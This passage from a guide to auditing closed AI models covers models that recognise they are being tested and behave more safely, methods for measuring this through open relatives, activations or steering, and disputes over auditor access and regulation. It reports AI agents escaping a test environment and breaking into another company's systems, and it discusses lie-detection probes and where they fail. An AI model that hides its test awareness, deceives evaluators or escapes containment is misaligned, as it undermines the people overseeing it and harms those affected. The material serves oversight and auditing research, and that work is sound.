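| The provider changed the model during the audit | Answers to the repeated check prompts shift, or early and late runs differ under the same framing |
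| The target recognised the test | The unsafe rate rises as the tasks come closer to real use |
| The auditor stopped when the results looked good | The number of runs differs from the plan, with no anytime-valid method to allow for it |
| The auditor counted repeats as independent | The report gives the number of runs but not the number of different tasks |
| The test could not detect unsafe acts | The tasks that should provoke them produce none |

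A registration can itself be faulty. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a system in which one company's AI agent checks the work of another's. The team planned a sealed trial with planted errors, but the reviewing agent found problems in their files that invalidated the seal. They accepted this, published the review and reported the trial as exploratory.

The hardest failure to spot is a model recognizing that it is being tested. Similar unsafe rates under every framing, as with Fable 5.1, don't rule this out. Apollo Research expects detection to get harder, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding that they know. An auditor can make the tasks more realistic by adapting them from real use, then check whether the unsafe rate changes. If the rate keeps rising as the tasks become more realistic, the latest figure is probably still too low.

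### A report template

The report should fit on one page, with the data and code in an appendix:

1. **Claim:** the exact quantity, the ceiling, and who judges an act unsafe
2. **Target:** version, provider, settings and dates
3. **Relatives:** how the auditor chose them, and the result from each
4. **Predictions:** what the auditor registered, where and when, and what would refute it
5. **Results:** counts of unsafe runs, total runs and different tasks for each framing
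6. **Controls:** what should have failed, and whether it did
7. **Assumptions:** each with the point at which it would change the verdict
8. **Departures:** every change to the plan and every failed prediction
9. **Verdict:** one or two sentences, with the version to which they apply

Each statement also needs a label showing its source. "Observed" means the auditor measured it in the target. "Transported" means the auditor measured it in the relatives and applied it to the target. "Assumed" means the auditor measured it in neither. A conclusion that combines several statements takes the weakest label among them.

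Here is the running example in that form, with invented results:

| Item | Statement | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With M off, the target acts unsafely in less than 30% of runs. | To be tested |
| Target | The provider served one unchanged model throughout. Daily check prompts showed no shift. | Assumed |
| Relatives | With M off, five relatives acted unsafely in 18–32% of runs, so the target's rate should lie between 9% and 41%. | Transported |
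| Prediction | No framing will push the target above 25%. This failed. | Transported |
| Results | The target acted unsafely in 28 of 400 test-like tasks, 68 of 400 deployment-like tasks and 120 of 400 tasks adapted from real use. No task appeared twice. | Observed |
| Results | The target sent private data to an outsider in 0 of 300 runs. The rate is below about 1% for prompts of this kind only. | Observed |
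| Control | The relatives predicted that the target would mention being tested in 40% of runs. It did so in 2%. The auditor had expected this prediction to fail. | Observed |
| Control | Told to exploit a flaw, the target did so in 19 of 20 runs, and the judge caught all 19. | Observed |
| Assumption | Framing affects safety only through M. This held in four of the five relatives. | Assumed |
| Assumption | The judge wrongly flags less than 6.7% of safe runs. In a sample of 200 safe runs labelled by people, it flagged four. | Assumed |
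| Inference | With M off, the target's unsafe rate is at least 25.5%, and probably 30% or more. | Assumed |
| Departures | The auditor made no changes to the plan. Two predictions failed: the 25% ceiling and, as expected, the rate at which the target mentions being tested. | – |
| Verdict | The audit does not support the claim. The relatives allow rates up to 41%, and this version of the target acted unsafely in 30% of tasks adapted from real use. | Observed for the 30%; transported for the 41% |

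## When the auditor needs access to the closed model itself

An audit built on open relatives doesn't measure how often M (awareness of being tested) is on in the target, or what the target does when someone switches M off. Auditors could measure the first by reading the target's activations. They could measure the second through a steerable endpoint, an interface that lets outsiders turn a steering direction on and off.

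### What each kind of access would measure

Suppose the auditor can read M on 1,000 test-like runs of the target, and 70 of the runs are unsafe. If M controls safety as in the running example, 45 of the 900 runs with M on are unsafe, and so are 25 of the 100 runs with M off. If the wording of the prompts controls safety instead and M is on equally often, 63 of the 900 runs with M on are unsafe, and so are 7 of the 100 with M off. The auditor can distinguish these two cases by reading M, but could never do so with prompts alone.

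The readings could still mislead if M and safe behaviour have a common cause, such as blatantly dangerous requests. They could then match the readings from a model where M does control safety. Switching M off would distinguish the two cases, because the unsafe rate would rise only if M controls safety.

A steerable endpoint would also narrow the estimate. Experiments on five relatives put the target's unsafe rate with M off between 9% and 41%. If the true rate were 25%, 400 runs of the target itself would give a 95% interval of about 21% to 29%, just low enough to support a ceiling of 30%. The auditor would still need the same controls as in an open relative, and an overlap with refusal could still bias the result.

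Testing whether a safeguard works only through M requires access to both read and set M. The auditor runs a prompt without the safeguard and reads M, then runs it again with the safeguard while holding M at that value. Any remaining change in the unsafe rate is the natural direct effect.

### The dispute over access

Apollo Research and AVERI, the institute that led *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside evaluators to have raw chains of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safety measures, and intermediate activations. If a developer steers its model to reduce test awareness, they want outsiders to have an equivalent endpoint. In general, they think outside evaluators should get whatever access the internal team used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

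Apollo Research and AVERI argue that safety training can stop a model from expressing a misaligned goal without removing the goal's internal representation. An auditor could then find evidence in the activations that is missing from the answers and written reasoning. This is plausible, but access to activations doesn't guarantee that an auditor can interpret them. Probes and similar tools did no better than chance on the open model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to recognise tests without saying so. Apollo Research and AVERI also want evaluators to assume that test awareness always materially affects black-box results. That is a reasonable precaution, although experiments on open models found effects that varied in size and sometimes went in opposite directions.

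Developers object that access could expose trade secrets, private data and security weaknesses. These concerns have some basis. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the length of its internal vectors. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how between them. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

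Charnock and colleagues think safeguards can probably manage these risks. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a special interface, or evaluators can work on site with accounts that expire. However, few such arrangements have had a realistic test. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial of secure enclaves by Anthropic and the UK's AISI. These enclaves are protected areas of a chip where each side can hide its material from the other. So far the trial has covered only small systems that aren't in commercial use.

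Outsiders can get very little access even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

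### Can data and compute replace access?

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could bargain with developers, who might offer more queries or computing power if they refuse to reveal activations. Their study, dated 25 November 2026, measures how far activations, queries and computing power can replace one another.

For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, the probe, to do the auditor's job. They then varied three things:

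- **Access:** the probe saw only the model's output, then also its raw score or log-probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output.
- **Data:** the number of queries to the model, or of labelled transcripts.
- **Compute:** the number of parameters in the probe. This stands for the auditor's computing capacity, not the cost of running the target.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds. Combinations that perform equally well form a level curve, like a contour on a map. If the curve includes both a combination with much access and little data and one with little access and much data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data, or the reverse.

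The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The probe was trained on 1,155 small classifiers and then tested on estimating the gap in others.

In the second task, the probe had to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the substitution hard to detect, the researchers chose a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with similar confidence. When the probe had access to hidden layers, these also came from the substituted input.

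The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe classified each reply as a lie or not. In the training examples, a system prompt instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and that prompt was not included in the probe's input.

| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Falls by 0.01–0.03 | Falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Falls by 0.02–0.10 |
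| Substituted answers (AUROC) | Rises by about 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with the layer nearest the output, then by at most 0.01 per layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

An auditor estimating the fairness gap could largely use data and compute in place of access. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. The unsafe rate in the running example is also a property of the model's outputs.

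More queries could not replace access to activations when detecting substituted answers. A probe that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction stayed at chance (0.50) however many queries it had. Activations from the layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer retains details of the input that later layers lose. If a developer runs internal checks on an auditor's behalf, activations might therefore help show whether it ran the right prompts. But these were tiny classifiers with five input numbers, and the simulated developer did not try to forge the activations.

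In lie detection, more transcripts partly made up for a lack of access to hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Results also differed a lot between models. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra data could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

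Access helped much less with unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training set and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model changed its usual answer because the situation suggested harm. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, and adding hidden layers to the log-probabilities made performance slightly worse. Similarly, a probe trained on prompts that openly announce a test might miss cases where the target recognizes a test from subtler cues, even with full access to the target.

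The study doesn't test whether open relatives can replace access to the closed model. In the first two tasks, the researchers trained the probes on other models, but at the higher access levels the probes still used the internal states of the model under audit. In the third, they trained a separate probe for each language model on that model's transcripts. The researchers read internal states but never changed them, so their results don't apply to steering.

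Their method could be extended to relatives quite easily. A researcher could feed Llama's transcripts to Qwen, read Qwen's activations, and see how much of the 0.13 gain remains. An auditor can do the same with a closed model's transcripts, which are available even when its activations aren't. If the relative's activations recovered most of the gain, there would be less reason to give auditors access to the target's activations for this task.

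Charnock and colleagues take a less flexible view, writing that different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutable, but the aspects they compare are access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator who has the full training data but can't see inside the model may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The researchers accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, since log-probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples.

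### Proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | Main additions | Use in an audit built on relatives |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Raw reasoning; versions from different stages of training or without safety training; safety filters switched off | Count mentions of tests; compare target and relative at the same stage of training |
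| AL2 | Log-probabilities; control over sampling; fine-tuning | Measure attribution fidelity; give both models the same fine-tuning and compare the results |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and logits | Fit a map from relative to target; read M; steer |

(Gradients show how a small change inside the model would change its output, and logits are the token scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities.)

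Fine-tuning at AL2 is especially useful because it allows the kind of comparison that worked best for emergent misalignment. AL3 removes the main obstacle to carrying directions over to the target, since the auditor can record the target's activations. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. An auditor should ask for activations by name, because Charnock and colleagues include them in their general description of grey-box access but not in their list for AL2.

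*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves:

- **AAL-1** takes weeks to a few months, relies heavily on the company's own statements, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000.
- **AAL-2** takes months, gives auditors grey-box access, and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors also check that the model they examined is the one customers get.
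- **AAL-3** gives white-box access to all models over several years.
- **AAL-4** aims to detect even deliberate, well-funded deception. Like AAL-3, it could cost several million dollars a year.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. An auditor doesn't need to wait for AAL-3 or AAL-4 to check a narrow claim about M. A steerable endpoint for one model would let the auditor measure the missing effect without seeing weights or activations. The auditor would have to trust that the endpoint does what the developer claims, and the developer would have to guard against misuse of a setting that may make the model less safe.

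### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on internal access. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that companies following the Code comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they fail to secure an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought.

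How much access this guarantees is open to dispute. Apollo Research describes the same list as access for in-house evaluators, and wants official guidance on what outsiders should get. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "appropriate" measures by their purpose and allows best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which would make black-box access the minimum. A recital in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* supports a stricter reading, because it recognises that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. An auditor therefore has a good argument for access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning, and a weaker one for access to activations.

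A company that uses no external evaluator has to justify this in its report to the EU's AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include obtaining access to models, began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These powers do not give private auditors a right of access.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither requires an independent audit. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but negotiators later removed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In both states, an outside auditor's access depends on the developer's consent.

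Illinois became the first state to require such audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The annual audits start in 2028. Auditors must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though developers may restrict copying and note-taking, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Auditors check whether a developer complies with the law and its own published safety framework. They would have a stronger case for internal access if the developer had promised internal tests in that framework, such as testing models with their awareness suppressed.

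A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further by requiring large developers to have an annual compliance audit, with access to systems and staff as well as records. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. Any security rules that developers imposed would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential information, and the organisation would have to report any material limit on its access. The bill would provide access to whatever information is "reasonably necessary" but doesn't specify activations or steering.

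The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would also override closely related state laws, and names those of California, New York and Illinois. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September 2026, and Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal in late November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

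### Which claims need inside access

The four safety claims from the running example need different amounts of access:

| Claim about the target | Open relatives | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe rate in ordinary use is below a ceiling | Suffice as an aid to black-box tests | Enough runs on prompts that represent ordinary use |
| M makes the target safer | Help: they supply a hypothesis and a procedure | A steerable endpoint, with control directions |
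| The target would stay safe with M off | Help: they supply a range | A steerable endpoint, with enough runs for the ceiling |
| A safeguard works only through M | Cannot replace inside access | Readings of M without the safeguard, and the ability to hold M at those values with it |

For the first claim, experiments on relatives can help the auditor choose which prompts to test, but the evidence comes from the target's own answers. If the auditor can't obtain realistic prompts and the target recognises the available ones as tests, the auditor needs inside access for this claim too.

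Relatives can provide stronger evidence about the third claim when the developer confirms that the target is a lightly fine-tuned version of an open model. If the open model's unsafe rate with M off is 10%, the ceiling is 30%, and errors in masked-target tests on many similar pairs never exceeded 5 percentage points, the auditor could reasonably accept the claim without inside access.

An auditor who can't get the access a claim requires should narrow the claim. For example, an auditor without access to M can report that "the target acted unsafely in 7% of test-like runs", but not that "the target is safe because it has good values, not because it suspects a test". The target's answers can also refute a claim without inside access. If the target acts unsafely too often on realistic prompts, the claim that it is safe in ordinary use is false, whether or not the developer shares its activations.
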